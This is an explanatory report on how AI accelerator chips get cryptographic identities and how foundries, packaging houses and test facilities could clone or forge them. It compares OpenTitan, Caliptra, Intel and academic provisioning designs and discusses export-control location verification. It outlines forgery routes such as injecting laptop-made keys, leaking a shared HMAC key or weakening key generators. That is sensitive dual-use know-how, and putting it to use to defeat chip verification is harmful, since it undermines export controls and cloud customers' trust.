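# Foundries, packaging houses and test facilities as parties able to clone or forge chip identities

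## How an AI chip gets its identity and which companies handle it

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running neural networks. Data center accelerators, such as Nvidia's Blackwell graphics processing units (GPUs), hold a secret number in their silicon. A chip can use this number to prove over a network that it is a genuine product and which individual unit it is. Cloud customers use this proof, called the chip's identity, to check that they are renting the hardware they pay for, and governments have begun to consider it as a way to track chips that fall under export controls.

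Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design accelerators but own no chip factories. Other firms make the silicon, package it, test it, mount it on boards and build it into servers. Along the way, the chip receives its keys, its settings and a certificate from its vendor, in steps known as provisioning. A company that handles the chip at the right moment might be able to copy a real identity or create a false one, and specialists disagree about how serious this risk is. Some think a vendor can arrange provisioning so that no factory can do either. Others think some trust in the factories is unavoidable, or that leaked keys and attacks on finished chips are the larger danger.

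### Keys, certificates and fuses

Chip identity relies on public-key cryptography. A person or a circuit picks a very large random number, the private key, and computes a second number from it, the public key. This computation is infeasible to reverse on present computers, so the owner can share the public key freely. Whoever has the private key can compute a signature on any message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message and was made with the matching private key. The private key held in a particular chip is called its device key.

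To test a chip's identity, a verifier sends it a random number, and the chip returns the number signed with its device key. Because the number is new each time, an old answer cannot be reused. A valid answer shows only that something holding the device key has replied. If the key exists in two places, the verifier cannot tell which one the reply came from.

The verifier also needs evidence that the public key belongs to a real chip and not to a software program. The vendor therefore issues a device certificate, a short file that contains the chip's public key, usually a serial number, and a signature made with the vendor's secret signing key. The verifier checks that signature with the matching public key, which has its own certificate, and so on up a chain to a root certificate that the verifier already has and accepts without proof. This chain lets the vendor keep the root key offline and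 use keys lower in the chain for daily signing on the production line.

Vendors keep signing keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that uses secret keys without revealing them. Factory equipment sends the HSM a public key and gets back a signed certificate. This setup makes the signing key very hard to steal, but it does much less to prevent misuse. The HSM cannot check whether a public key belongs to a real chip, so someone who can submit requests may be able to forge an identity without stealing the signing key.

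The device key is usually stored in a bank of fuses, which is memory that can be written only once. Fuses also hold settings, including the one that disables test access before the chip is sold. A key can get into the fuses in two ways. Outside equipment can generate the key and write it in, so the key exists at least briefly on someone else's machine. Alternatively, a circuit on the chip can generate random bits and burn them into the fuses, so that only the public key ever leaves the chip.

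A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from random manufacturing differences between transistors, so the chip doesn't have to store the key. One common design reads the values that a block of memory cells takes when the power comes on, since these differences make each cell slightly more likely to start as 0 or as 1. A few cells change value between starts, so the chip combines the reading with error-correction data, saved at the factory, to recover the same key every time. "Unclonable" means that nobody can build a second die with the same differences, but anyone who manages to read out the key can still copy it.

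During provisioning, the vendor also creates enrollment records, which link each chip's serial number to its public key or, with a PUF, to its fingerprint. The root of trust is the small part of a chip or board that holds the device key. When the finished chip starts, the root of trust begins secure boot, which lets only firmware with a valid signature run. The chip can then produce an attestation, a signed report of its identity and the firmware it is running.

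Nvidia described how this works in practice in a May 2026 post on its Fleet Intelligence monitoring service. A small program on the server collects measurements from the GPU, signed under certificates that lead back to Nvidia's root of trust. An Nvidia service compares them with reference values that Nvidia produced along with the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand and covers the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence monitors the older Hopper chips but does not attest them.

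### From layout to server

Nvidia sends the finished layout of its Blackwell B200 chip to TSMC, the foundry in Taiwan. The layout is a set of files that gives the shape of every layer of the chip. A mask shop, usually TSMC's own for chips this advanced, turns each layer into a mask, a plate whose pattern a lithography machine projects onto the wafer. The mask shop and the foundry then have a full physical description of the chip, including its key generator, its fuse bank and the logic that protects them.

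A set of masks prints the same design on every die, so the masks cannot supply the secret that identifies an individual chip. That secret has to come later, from random variation in the silicon or from a step that writes it to the chip. If a designer carelessly put a secret shared by all chips in the layout, the foundry could read it there.

Wafer fabrication takes about three months, during which TSMC controls the process recipe and therefore the electrical behavior of every transistor, including those meant to produce randomness. TSMC also has custody of all the wafers, both good and defective, and any it makes beyond the order would give it genuine dies that have no certificates.

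The dies first receive power at wafer sort. Fine needles touch the contacts of each of the sixty or so large dies on a wafer, and a tester from a firm such as Advantest or Teradyne runs a test program to find the ones that work. The foundry may do this itself or send the wafers to a test house, a company that tests chips for others. Whoever does it holds the test program, the routine that writes fuses, and a map of good and bad dies. Wafer sort is the earliest practical time to write individual data into a die, typically its lot, wafer number and position. Some vendors also add keys.

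The next step is advanced packaging. For a B200, TSMC uses a process it calls CoWoS to join two GPU dies with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung make. OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies), such as ASE's subsidiary SPIL and the American company Amkor, do part of this work. The packaging house holds loose, tested dies and the record of which die went into which package. That record matters because it links the device key, which sits in a particular die, to the package the customer buys.

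More identity-related material can collect in one place at final test than at any other stage. King Yuan Electronics of Taiwan is the best-known test house for Nvidia's GPUs. The test house runs the packaged chip hot and at full speed, sorts it into a product grade and writes the fuses that fix the grade. Many vendors also provision chips at this stage, because a chip that has come this far will probably be sold, and then permanently disable test access. Depending on the vendor's arrangements, the test house may have the test program, the fuse writer, a connection to the HSM that signs certificates, and the enrollment records until they reach the vendor.

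Board makers such as Foxconn and Wistron then solder the package to a board with its power circuits and a flash memory chip that stores firmware. They hold the firmware image and the board serial numbers, and on some designs they fit a separate root-of-trust chip with its own key and certificate. Server integrators such as Quanta, Wiwynn, Dell, Supermicro and again Foxconn put the boards into servers and load more firmware, including firmware for the controller that operators use to manage the server remotely. They also record which server each GPU went into and who received it. The GPU's own identity is already set by this stage, but the integrator still controls the hardware, firmware and records around it.

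One company can handle several of the seven steps. TSMC can do everything from the masks to the packaging, and Foxconn makes both boards and servers. An attack that needs two kinds of access, such as to the layout and the fuse writer, may therefore involve only one firm.

### Four ways for an identity to be false

People often use "fake chips" to mean any of four outcomes, which need separate names so that we can ask who could cause each one.

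A cloned identity is a copy of a real chip's device key, used in other hardware or in software. The real chip still exists, and the verifier sees that chip's serial number when it checks the clone. A forged identity is a new key that has a valid device certificate but belongs to no genuine chip. Cryptographic checks cannot detect the forgery, because the vendor's signature is valid. Only outside evidence, such as the absence of a matching production record, could expose it.

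When a key has been weakened, the chip and its certificate are genuine, but the key came from a source that an insider can predict. Suppose a key generator should produce 256 unpredictable bits but, because of a planted flaw, produces only 32, which leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys. The insider can compute the public key for each and look for the one in the chip's certificate. At ten thousand tries a second, checking them all takes about five days. The insider can then clone the chip's identity without having touched the finished chip.

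In the last outcome, someone attaches a genuine identity to other hardware without copying a key or misusing a signature. They take the part that holds the key, such as a root-of-trust chip from a scrapped board, and use it to authenticate equipment that the certificate does not describe.

The difference between cloning and forging is largely one of scale. For example, a vendor sells 1,000 chips, numbered 1 to 1,000, and a thief extracts the device key of chip 17. He can load the key into any number of machines, but they will all identify as chip 17, and a registry that counts each number once will count them as one chip. If two copies report from different cities at the same time, the duplication can be detected. The vendor can then cancel chip 17 while the other 999 remain trusted.

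Now suppose that the thief can use the signing key. In seconds, he can generate 5,000 key pairs on a laptop and sign certificates for chips 1,001 to 6,000. Each has its own number, and all of them pass. He could as easily have made 50,000. Canceling the signing key would also invalidate the 1,000 genuine certificates, unless the vendor has a separate and trustworthy list of the chips it made. Large-scale cloning falls between these cases. If outside equipment generated the device keys and somebody kept a log, the thief can make up to 1,000 clones, the number of chips actually produced.

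### What governments want from chip identity

Chips interest policymakers because they are physical and scarce, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, drew on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers to describe how governments might use functions built into AI hardware. They discuss location checks, licenses without which a chip will not run, proof of how many accelerators make up a cluster, and verifiable reports on training runs, which could support agreements between countries. They ask for protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. That standard is demanding for such a long supply chain, and each of these uses fails in a different way if chip identities are false.

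Location checks are the closest to practical use. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had privately demonstrated an optional software feature that uses the GPU's security functions and communication delay. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have also demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a server at a known place sends a query and receives a signed answer 10 milliseconds later, the signer is at most 1,000 kilometers away. However, the check locates the holder of the device key, which may not be the original chip. If the identity has been cloned, an ordinary computer near the server can answer while the real accelerator works on another continent,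 and more precise timing will not reveal this.

A chip registry, which lists each unit with its owner and location, depends on the same thing. Cloned or forged identities can make a declared data center look full in the registry after the real chips have left. Under a licensing scheme, genuine chips that share one copied device key could all run on a license meant for one of them. In an arms-control setting, software with a forged identity could sign a report about a training run that never took place on the hardware named. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable monitoring might one day reduce the need for broad export controls, though confidence would perhaps have to be extremely high before any government rolled them back, and doubts about the factories lower that confidence.

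On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (younger cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their products (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The service was already monitoring more than 100,000 GPUs. It offers no attestation for Hopper chips, so any Hopper chips in a neocloud's fleet will report without that cryptographic check.

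### US law on location verification in December 2026

The main American proposal, the Chip Security Act, was close to becoming law but had not done so as of December 4, 2026. As introduced, Senator Tom Cotton's Senate version would have given exporters 180 days to fit covered chips with location verification, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The House bill, H.R. 3447, dates from May 15, 2025, and a committee voted 42 to 0 in favor of it on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

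Supporters then sought to attach the measure to the defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. By November the Senate's version included it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put it in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Negotiators had not yet released the text, and both chambers and the president still had to act.

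Under the most detailed public draft of the law, an exporter could in principle comply without using a device key. Representative Bill Huizenga offered that draft in June 2026 as an amendment to the House defense bill, and the final wording may differ. Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Department one year to require that exported data-center AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted them. A timed query to the chip would qualify, as would periodic inspections at the customer's site or "attestations" by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. "Attestations" here means the company's assurances, not signatures produced by the chips.

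The draft also states that nothing in the section directs the department to apply the mechanism requirements to a firm that fabricates chips unless it also designs them, which would leave out a pure foundry such as TSMC. Another clause lets the department keep a record of covered chips, with the location and current user of each, and require anyone involved in their manufacture to supply information for it. A foundry might therefore have to contribute to the record but have no duty under the section to protect the keys that would make its entries trustworthy. The draft does call for a later study of how easily others could tamper with the mechanisms and what it would cost to defeat them at scale. The department would have two years to deliver the study, a year after the first requirements took effect.

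## The view that factories can be made unable to forge identities

Some engineers who design provisioning assume that the factory may be hostile. Palmer, Edery and colleagues (2023), in *Attestation of System Components v1.1*, advise chip makers to protect keys on the assumption that "manufacturing networks are fully compromised". They wrote for the Open Compute Project, an industry group in which cloud companies and chip makers publish shared hardware designs. OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open designs for a root of trust, are based on a similar assumption. An Intel certificate service for chips that outside companies test is partly based on it too.

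In all of them, the chip generates its own device key, and an HSM belonging to a party other than the test house signs the device certificate. The test house's equipment only carries messages between the two. It never holds the device key, so it cannot clone the chip, and it never holds the signing key, so it cannot issue a certificate by itself.

However, a factory that only relays messages can still change them. An HSM alone can't check where a public key came from, so a test house with 1,000 chips on its line might send it 1,001 keys, including one generated on a laptop. The real chips can't use certificates to prove they are genuine, because they don't have any yet. The designs differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

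### OpenTitan: the chip makes its own secrets

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a small security chip that serves as a root of trust. Its *Device Provisioning* document describes the foundry and the OSAT as "untrusted to maintain the secrecy" of the chip's secrets and of the keys that sign certificates. Apart from the chip itself, the only machine on the factory floor that the plan trusts with secrets is the provisioning appliance, a server that runs signed software and has an HSM attached. A cloud service authenticates the appliance, then sends it its own secrets in encrypted form. The tester sits between the appliance and the chip.

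When the chip makes its own secrets, provisioning goes as follows:

1. The tester reads the chip's identifier, unlocks the chip with tokens from the appliance, and loads a program called the personalization software.
2. The chip checks the program's signature against a public key in its read-only memory, and runs the program only if the signature is valid.
3. The program takes random bits from a source on the chip, turns them into the device secrets, writes these to fuses and flash memory, and locks the fuses.
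4. The chip computes its public key and sends it out with the identifier and an integrity tag.
5. The tester passes the message to the appliance, which checks the tag and then signs a certificate for the public key.
6. The certificate travels back with a tag of its own, which the chip checks before it stores the certificate. The tester then loads the factory firmware, and a last test compares the chip's public key with the certificate.

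The signature check in step 2 keeps the test house from loading its own program, which might print out the secrets or use a number the test house already knows. Nobody can switch the check off, so an attacker would need the chip maker's code-signing key. The random source in step 3 still has to be sound, and the foundry builds it.

The integrity tag protects against tampering by the laptop. It is a short value computed from the message and a secret that the chip and the appliance share. If the tester swaps in another public key, the tag no longer matches the message, and the tester can't compute a new one without the secret. Protection against forged identities therefore depends on how that secret got into the chip.

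*Device Provisioning* calls for an "authentication function" without specifying one, and assumes that the foundry and the OSAT do not collude to attack it. OpenTitan's *Provisioning System* (2025), which documents the project's working software, describes one. At wafer sort, the appliance generates a 256-bit wafer authentication secret, and the tester delivers it to the chip. At final test, the chip uses a key derived from that secret to sign the data for its certificate, and the appliance checks the signature before issuing anything.

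This defends well against a company that does only final test, because the chip already holds the secret when it arrives. It defends less well against the company that ran wafer sort, because the secret passed through that company's tester and a dishonest operator might have kept a copy.

The working software has two other protections. The chip receives its device secrets only after its test and debug ports have closed, so the tester can't use those ports to read them. The software on the tester must also present a product-specific token before the appliance will accept its requests. A stronger check, in which the tester and the appliance authenticate each other with certificates, is optional.

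### Injection: another machine makes the secrets

OpenTitan also supports injection, in which the appliance generates the device secrets and sends them to the chip. The chip first creates a temporary key pair and sends out the public key with an integrity tag. After checking the tag, the appliance generates the device secrets and the certificate and encrypts them so that only that chip can read them. The chip decrypts the package, checks that it came from a sender listed in the signed personalization software, and installs the contents. The tester relays the secrets only in encrypted form.

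The two flows differ mainly in what a thief could get from the appliance. Either flow may give him the use of the signing key, but only injection might also leave a record of device secrets that he could use to clone chips.

Palmer and colleagues recommend that each device generate its own secret and key pair, because injecting them from outside exposes them to attacks that are otherwise absent or much reduced. Many companies prefer injection, they explain, because external equipment generates keys much faster than a small circuit on a chip and can produce a key and its certificate together without waiting for the chip to reply. A vendor that injects the secret can also work out the chip's public key, so the production line needs no certificate authority.

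External equipment can also test randomness more thoroughly. A faulty generator might produce numbers that look random on any one chip but are related across thousands of chips, and a chip that tests only itself would miss this. Palmer and colleagues cite work from 2013 in which Daniel Bernstein and others recovered the private keys of certified smart cards by factoring their public keys. Generating the key on the chip keeps it away from the factory's machines but makes its quality harder to check.

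Their specification allows the secret and key pair to be made inside or outside the device, but requires the company that provisions the device to report which of three methods it used: the device made both, the device computed the key pair from an injected secret, or both came from outside. A buyer of AI chips could ask the vendor for the same information, which would show whether any machine outside the chip had ever held the device key or a secret from which to compute it.

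### Caliptra: a protected request for a certificate

Caliptra is a root-of-trust block that designers build into larger chips such as processors and accelerators, where it takes up about a quarter of a square millimeter. AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed to version 2.0 of its specification, from the Open Compute Project (2025), so the design is closer to AI hardware than OpenTitan's separate chip.

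Each Caliptra block starts from a 512-bit secret in the fuses. The block's own random number generator can produce the secret, in which case the tester only sets a bit to request it and waits until the chip signals that the secret is ready to burn into the fuses. An HSM or other outside equipment can instead produce the secret and write it into the fuses, as in version 1.0.

The fuses hold the number in scrambled form. At each cold start, the hardware unscrambles it with an obfuscation key built into the design, derives the device key from the result, and erases the unscrambled copy. A test facility that knows the injected number therefore can't compute the device key without the obfuscation key. It might still inject the same number into two chips, which would give both the same device key. The specification tells vendors to consider this attack and whether anyone involved in injection could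 use the obfuscation key.

To get its certificate, the chip produces a certificate signing request, a standard file that contains the public key and a signature made with the matching private key. The signature shows that the sender has the private key, but a laptop can produce an equally valid request for its own key. The Open Compute Project acknowledges that version 1.0 alone did not prevent an attacker positioned between the chip and the HSM from submitting their own request and receiving a certificate.

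Caliptra 2.0 protects the request with an HMAC, a checksum that only someone with a particular secret key can compute. The *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* from CHIPS Alliance, the open-source hardware group that hosts Caliptra's code, describes the procedure. The tester gets the request and its HMAC from the chip and forwards both to the HSM, which verifies the HMAC and then signs the certificate. The guide is advisory, and a vendor can use the Caliptra trademark without following it.

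Anyone who learns the HMAC key can defeat the protection. The HSM has to recompute the HMAC to check it, so the key must exist in at least two places, the chip and the HSM. Caliptra's hardware specification lists a key for this purpose among the new features of version 2.0. The CHIPS Alliance guide does not give the key's origin, but its reference list of fuses covers the device secret, the unlock tokens and the secure boot keys, and has no entry for an HMAC key. The chip maker therefore probably wires the key into the circuit, as it does with the token that first unlocks a blank chip.

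If that is right, all chips of one model probably share the same HMAC key. The people who run the HSM and some of the chip's designers could know it, and the foundry might recover it from the layout. If the key leaked even once, a test house could use a laptop to get certificates for any number of keys. A vendor could limit the damage from a leak by extending the list of fuses and giving each chip its own HMAC key. The equipment that writes those fuses would then handle the keys, as OpenTitan's wafer-sort tester handles the wafer authentication secret.

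### Intel: signing away from the test floor

OpenTitan's appliance is in the test house, where staff have physical access to it. Intel's service avoids this by signing elsewhere. Chowdhury, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), who work at Intel, describe a flow with two sessions on the OSAT's equipment and a remote step in between.

At die sort, Intel's term for wafer sort, the tester reads the public key from each die. The keys go into a manifest file, along with details such as each die's unique identifier. The manifest is signed with a key that the certificate facility already trusts, then sent to the facility over a secure connection. The facility turns each entry into a certificate request and passes it to a certificate authority. This authority may be provided by the customer, or it may be Intel's own, which keeps its HSMs in a secure site cut off from outside networks. The certificates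 return to the OSAT, which writes them into the chips' fuses or flash memory at a later test and then disables access to that storage.

Chowdhury and colleagues argue that sending the certificate back adds no risk of exposure, even at a third party's site, because a certificate contains no secrets. That seems right, since the signature would no longer match if the OSAT altered a certificate, and a copied certificate is useless without the device key.

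The outbound trip is less secure. The manifest's signature shows that the file hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that every key in it came from a chip. In OpenTitan and Caliptra, the chip authenticates its own public key, but the published Intel flow includes no such step. If a dishonest operator can add an entry before the manifest is signed, the remote facility has no cryptographic reason to reject that entry. The facility could compare the number of entries with the number of good dies, and Palmer and colleagues recommend auditing production and scrap quantities. An operator could still make the totals agree by reporting a few good dies as bad, or bad dies as good.

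Chowdhury and colleagues consider a PUF one of the best sources for the device key, because the key then never has to leave the die. An on-chip random number generator is another option. Their service also accepts keys made elsewhere, including at Intel's own key generation facility, and injects them during manufacturing, which they describe as cheaper and more flexible for customers. With that option, a secret has to reach the factory, and the certificate flow no longer keeps the device key from other parties.

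Caliptra also accepts a secret from outside, and OpenTitan has an injection flow, so a vendor can adopt any of the three designs and still inject keys. A buyer who knows only which design a chip uses cannot tell where its key came from.

### Certificates that the customer issues

The factory loses more of its power to forge identities if nobody signs a chip's certificate until the chip has left the building. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, describes such an arrangement for chips that a vendor builds for one customer. The tester collects the certificate requests, and the chips ship with their secrets but without certificates. The vendor sends the requests securely to the customer, who signs them as the chips arrive. A forger who makes up a request on a laptop gains little if the customer signs only for chips it has in hand. For chips that a vendor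 sells on the open market, in the paper's scheme, the vendor's own certificate authority signs, and the chips ship fully provisioned.

A draft Open Compute Project specification by D Amato, Bellock and colleagues at AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom describes how a buyer on the open market can add its own certificate to a chip after delivery. The buyer relies on the vendor's certificate once, when it enrolls the chip, and on its own after that. If someone later steals the vendor's signing key, the identities they forge with it will not pass the buyer's checks.

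The draft also deals with the weakness in ordinary certificate requests. The buyer sends a fresh random number when asking for a request, and the chip signs its whole reply with a key that already has a certificate, so the buyer can tell which chip the request came from. This doesn't help with the first certificate, because a new chip has no certified key to sign with.

Caliptra gives the buyer some protection against device secrets stolen at the factory. The buyer can burn its own random bits into reserved fuses, and the chip derives a second key from those bits and the factory secret. A thief who knows only the factory secret can't compute the second key but could still impersonate the chip during enrollment, so the Open Compute Project tells buyers not to rely on the factory identity alone at that point. Physical custody of the chip would be another kind of evidence.

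These measures suit a cloud company that wants to verify its own fleet. They help much less with export controls, because the operator who burns the bits and issues the certificate may be the party that a government wants to check. The government would then have to rely on the vendor's certificate, and therefore on what happened at the factory.

### What each design still assumes

None of these projects claims that provisioning is safe at every site. Palmer and colleagues require a trusted facility with a secure channel to the device, and note that the certificate authority can't yet challenge the chip because the chip has no root of trust. OpenTitan, in *Device Attestation*, likewise expects provisioning to take place in a "secure facility". Caliptra's specification calls security during manufacturing critical but leaves it and the OSAT's work out of scope.

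The view is therefore strongest on cloning by a test house, because the tester has no ordinary way to obtain the device key if the chip closes its test ports before making its own secrets. To prevent forging, the designs replace general trust in the factory with trust in a few specific things, such as one shared secret or one signed file.

| Design | What it removes from the tester's reach | What it still assumes |
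|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan, secrets made on the chip | The device key, the signing key, and the ability to substitute a public key | The random source is sound, the appliance is secure, and nobody at wafer sort kept or shared the authentication secret |
| OpenTitan, injected secrets | The same, because the secrets pass through the tester encrypted | The appliance does not leak device secrets, and nobody kept or shared the authentication secret |
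| Caliptra 2.0, secret made on the chip | The device key, the signing key, and the ability to substitute a request | The random source is sound, the HMAC key stays secret, and the vendor uses the HMAC check |
| Caliptra 2.0, injected secret | The device key, if the tester lacks the obfuscation key, and the signing key | Nobody injects one number into several chips, and both the obfuscation key and the HMAC key stay secret |
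| Intel's service, key made on the chip | The device key and the signing key | Every public key in the manifest came from a real die |
| Intel's service, injected key | The signing key | Everyone who makes, carries or injects the device keys protects them, and the manifest is honest |
| Certificate issued by the customer | The customer's signing key and any random bits the customer adds | The chip was genuine at enrollment, and whoever relies on the certificate trusts the customer |

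## The view that chip makers and testers must still be trusted

The OpenTitan, Caliptra and Intel designs all depend on someone in the factory having acted honestly before a chip requests its first certificate. The opposing view is that better engineering will not change this, because a new chip can prove its identity only with what the factories gave it, so a vendor must trust at least one company, though it can choose which.

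### The argument

When a signer receives a public key from a test floor, the argument that it has to trust somebody there runs as follows:

1. The signer knows a new chip only through messages that the factory's equipment carries.
2. A message is evidence of a real chip only if an impostor couldn't have produced it.
3. A real chip can produce such a message only by using a secret that it already contains.
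4. That secret is part of the design, or somebody wrote it into the die, or it arose in the die by chance.
5. The foundry can read a secret in the design, and whoever writes a secret into the die can keep a copy. The signer can't recognize a chance value until somebody at the factory has measured and reported it.
6. Therefore the foundry and the testers, between them, can get a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist.

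The conclusion doesn't imply that either company could do this alone, so the signer may need only one of them to be honest.

*Secure provisioning in an untrusted environment* (Hartley, Tkacik and colleagues, 2015), a Freescale patent, describes chips designed with secret values in their logic gates, fuses or read-only memory. Each chip combines these values with a hash of a public key to derive a signing key, which is the same for every chip in the batch. To show that it is genuine, a chip signs a random challenge along with its own identifier. Anyone who learns the secret values can compute the signing key on a laptop and produce equally valid signatures. The server refuses identifiers it has seen before, or stops after a set number of chips. This limits how many false chips can pass, but a false chip with a new identifier is still accepted until the quota runs out.

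Values in logic gates or read-only memory are part of the layout, which the foundry has on file. *SAP* (Sami, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a designer can't hide any secret in the layout from the foundry. That may be too pessimistic about a well-disguised value among billions of transistors, but the foundry has years to look, and if all the chips share the value, it only has to find it once.

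Writing the secret into fuses keeps it out of the layout but exposes it to the tester. The vendor can't solve this by encrypting the secret on the way, because a blank die has no key to decrypt it with unless the key is in the design, where the foundry can read it. The die could generate a temporary key pair and send out the public key, but the tester could substitute its own, so the vendor would still have to establish where the public key came from. In OpenTitan's provisioning plan, the tokens that later unlock a die for testing reach it unencrypted for the same reason.

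A PUF avoids both problems, because nobody chose its value. But the signer needs to know what value to expect, and the first reading passes through the tester, who could report an invented one. Published protocols that authenticate chips by PUF generally begin by enrolling the chip in a secure place. A PUF can therefore make an enrolled chip very hard to copy, but it gives no evidence that the chip was real when it was enrolled.

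So premises 4 and 5 hold up well. Premises 1 and 3 are more doubtful, because the signer might have the chip in its own custody, or something other than a secret might distinguish a chip from a laptop.

### Collusion

A vendor can make forgery harder by splitting what a forger needs between companies. The foundry may know a secret in the layout but have no connection to the signer, while the outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) has the connection but not the secret. OpenTitan relies on this split when it assumes that the foundry does not collude with the OSAT. If they did collude, the foundry could supply the secret and the OSAT could submit the false key.

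The assumption also doesn't cover a case that requires no collusion. A test house that does both wafer sort and final test handles OpenTitan's authentication secret and has the connection to the signer, so it could forge identities even if it is independent of the foundry.

Intel's flow also depends on who controls the key that signs the manifest, the file of public keys from die sort. Chowdhury and colleagues say the signed manifest is created during die sort at the OSAT, so the test floor must have access to that key or to an HSM that signs with it on request. If the OSAT holds the key, its signature shows only that the OSAT vouches for the list. If Intel owns an HSM on the site, the OSAT can't steal the key but may still choose which entries to send to the HSM.

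In *The Curious Case of Trusted IC Provisioning in Untrusted Testing Facilities*, Ray, Deb Nath and colleagues (2021) considered chips that receive keys and other sensitive data through a root of trust. Their main objection to existing defenses was that an untrusted test site could collude with a foundry, allowing attacks that the usual threat models leave out. They examined chip authentication and design obfuscation and judged both inadequate.

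Obfuscation, also called logic locking, adds gates to a circuit so that it works properly only after it receives a key. The foundry can then make the chip without being able to read or use the full design. But someone has to load the key, often at the test site that the vendor distrusts. Even if the key arrives safely, partners can combine what they have to attack the lock. A method called the Boolean satisfiability attack can work out a locked design from the list of its gates, a working chip and access to the chip's internal registers. The foundry has the list, and a test house that also provisions chips may have the other two.

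The paper's abstract claims to show that the defenses are inadequate, but reports no attack on a manufactured chip or a working production line. The references include EPIC and HARPOON, locking schemes from 2008 and 2009, but not OpenTitan. The result is best taken as a point about threat models: a defense that is sound against a dishonest tester may fail if the foundry helps the tester. The paper doesn't estimate how likely such help is. *PROTECTS* (2023), which two of its authors, Sandip Ray and Swarup Bhunia, wrote with others, again finds that existing provisioning methods are inadequate when both the foundry and the test site are untrustworthy.

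*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a method for comparing collusions. The analyst gives a score of 10 to the threat from all the relevant parties acting together, then removes parties and judges how far the score falls. In the paper's example of a malicious circuit hidden in a chip, the score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. The scores only rank the threats, and they depend on the analyst's judgment. Neither of the paper's two worked examples concerns forged identities. If we apply the method to forgery, the foundry and the final tester together should rank well above either alone, because the foundry knows the design and the tester has access to the signer.

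### POCA: a deadline in place of a secret

Sami, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *POCA*, propose a way to authenticate a chip when it first receives power, at wafer sort, even if it contains no secret. The proposal relies on a real chip being able to respond to a certain query faster than an impostor can. This directly challenges premise 3.

The *SAP* paper reuses the protocol and describes its steps. The designer adds a small shift register with nonlinear feedback, whose contents change every clock cycle by a fixed rule. A challenge consists of a starting value and a number of cycles, and the response is the register's contents after those cycles. Before production, the designer computes the responses to many challenges and sends them to an HSM on the test floor.

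At wafer sort, the HSM sends a challenge through the tester and starts a timer. The chip generates a temporary private key, computes the matching public key and a hash of it, and masks both with the response from its register. If the result arrives before the deadline, the HSM removes the mask with its stored copy of the response and checks that the public key matches the hash. It then sends the chip its own public key. The two sides use these keys to compute a shared secret, which the tester can't work out from the messages it has carried. The HSM uses the shared secret to encrypt whatever the chip needs next, and never reuses the challenge.

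The foundry can learn the register's rule from the layout, but Sami and colleagues argue that this doesn't help it much. Software that imitates the register runs slower than the real circuit and misses the deadline. The foundry can't prepare a table of answers in advance because a 160-bit challenge has about 10<sup>48</sup> possible values. Extra genuine chips don't help either, they say, because only one chip ends up with the shared secret and the HSM authorizes only a fixed number.

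These arguments work against an attacker with a laptop but are less convincing against a company that can build hardware. The foundry could make a copy of the register that outputs its response to an operator, who then uses it to mask his own public key. An extra chip built to the original design wouldn't output the response this way, so the reply about extra chips doesn't cover this case. The 2021 team implemented POCA on reconfigurable chips (FPGAs) and as a custom chip, so the register evidently doesn't need the genuine die. Whether a copy would meet the deadline depends on how fast the real chip runs at wafer sort and how much delay the HSM allows for the tester.

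The team wrote in 2021 that POCA resists every attack known to them. *SAP* reports chip area, power, the speed of each operation and simulation times for different numbers of cycles. It also reports that the masked message differs from the response in about half its bits, as two unrelated random strings would. The simulation times are useful evidence about software impostors, but a foundry's best impostor would be a circuit. POCA also needs the HSM to keep its stored responses secret, since a tester who knew them in advance could easily meet the deadline.

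### CITADEL: the chip inside the HSM

Another option is to stop relying on messages that the tester carries. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes CITADEL, a security subsystem for large chips with its own small processor. The chip is physically placed inside an HSM when it first registers its identity. This removes premise 1, because the HSM is connected to the chip itself.

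The chip reads PUFs spread across its circuits, combines the readings and hashes them into a 256-bit identifier. It encrypts the identifier with a key from the HSM and sends it to an online registry, which rejects any identifier it already has. The test house can't read the identifier in transit and use it to register a counterfeit.

The HSM is now the part that must be trusted. Raj and colleagues compare it to a cash machine, which a criminal might wreck but can't make misbehave. They assume this, citing earlier research, and don't test it. Three of the four people who wrote *The Curious Case*, which pressed the collusion objection, went on to co-write the CITADEL paper, which relies on a trusted machine in the factory.

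In measurements on three small test designs, CITADEL added between 10.5 and 17.5 percent to the chip's area and between 10.9 and 17.9 percent to its power use. The subsystem takes up about 0.76 square millimeters in an old 45-nanometer process. That would be less than a tenth of a percent of an 800-square-millimeter accelerator die, though the circuits connecting it to the rest of the chip would add more.

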